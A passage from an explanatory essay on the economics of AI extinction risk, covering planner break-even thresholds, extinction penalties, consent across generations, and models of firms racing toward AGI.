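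The comparison is too strict when a risk estimate includes outcomes that people would survive. Suppose losing control of AI leaves humanity with a future half as good as the ordinary one. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the highest acceptable probability of that outcome is 9.3%, compared with 4.9% for extinction (computed here). The comparison is also too strict when the catastrophe would come late in the century.

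The estimates may also include AI projects that the planner would never approve. A forecast for the whole century has to allow for careless developers and for whatever safety work people do. A planner deciding whether to approve one system needs to know the risk from that system and how much AI risk would remain without it.

### Should one planner decide for everybody?

Jones concedes that many people would consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. The surviving 90% could still rebuild and have children.

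Someone who accepts this objection can keep the model and its break-even rule by adding a penalty for extinction. If the penalty equals the value of the entire ordinary future, the threshold for 10% growth falls from 36% to 22% with log utility, and from 4.9% to 2.5% with γ = 2. Lowering the log-utility threshold to 5% would require a penalty about ten times the value of the ordinary future (all computed here). Defenders of the model can point out that the planner already counts future generations, although at a discount, so the penalty should cover only what that calculation leaves out.

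The planner also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Suppose a successful AI would give everyone 20 more years of life. Someone with five years left would increase their life expectancy by accepting any extinction risk below 80%. For someone with 60 years left, the limit is 25% (computed here). Anyone who would gain nothing from the AI should refuse any risk, so the threshold would be zero if everyone had to consent.

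A common reply is that almost every public decision creates winners and losers. Governments set speed limits and approve medicines without unanimous consent, and they can tax the winners to compensate the losers. Compensation works less well for AI extinction risk, because nobody would be left to receive it after extinction.

A planner who gives extra weight to the worst off might launch AI sooner because, as Bostrom points out, people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. This reasoning assumes that the benefits reach those people, which faster growth alone does not guarantee.

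### Companies that race

No single planner controls AI development. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first but leaves less for safety. When the same resources are spread across more firms, the industry puts more into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

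A simplified example shows why. Suppose a company would gain 10 from winning and lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. With no rivals, the company would expect to lose 12 by building AGI, so it would not build it. If a rival will build AGI anyway, the company expects to lose 20 by staying out and 16 by joining the race with an even chance of winning. It would join even if joining raised the chance of catastrophe to 22%, because it would then expect to lose about 18, still less than 20. Dziuda makes the same argument in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hit the firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

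A company in this position compares its AI with the rival's rather than with a safe future, so it will accept any risk lower than the rival's, even one far above the planner's threshold. If every company reasons this way, the race can continue at a level of risk that all of them would reject if they decided together.

Economists disagree about whether more competitors make this worse. In the model in *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones reduce recklessness. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause premature deployment, but also that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

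Defenders of the planner can answer that the threshold is meant to give governments a standard for judging the race and a reason to change its incentives, not to predict what companies will do. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can credibly commit to moving more slowly leads its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A cautious public AI project can sometimes reduce the risk too. Limiting computing power is less reliable, because extra resources can lead firms to invest more in safety when there are only a few of them. Jones, who expects the unregulated outcome to be inefficient, asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.
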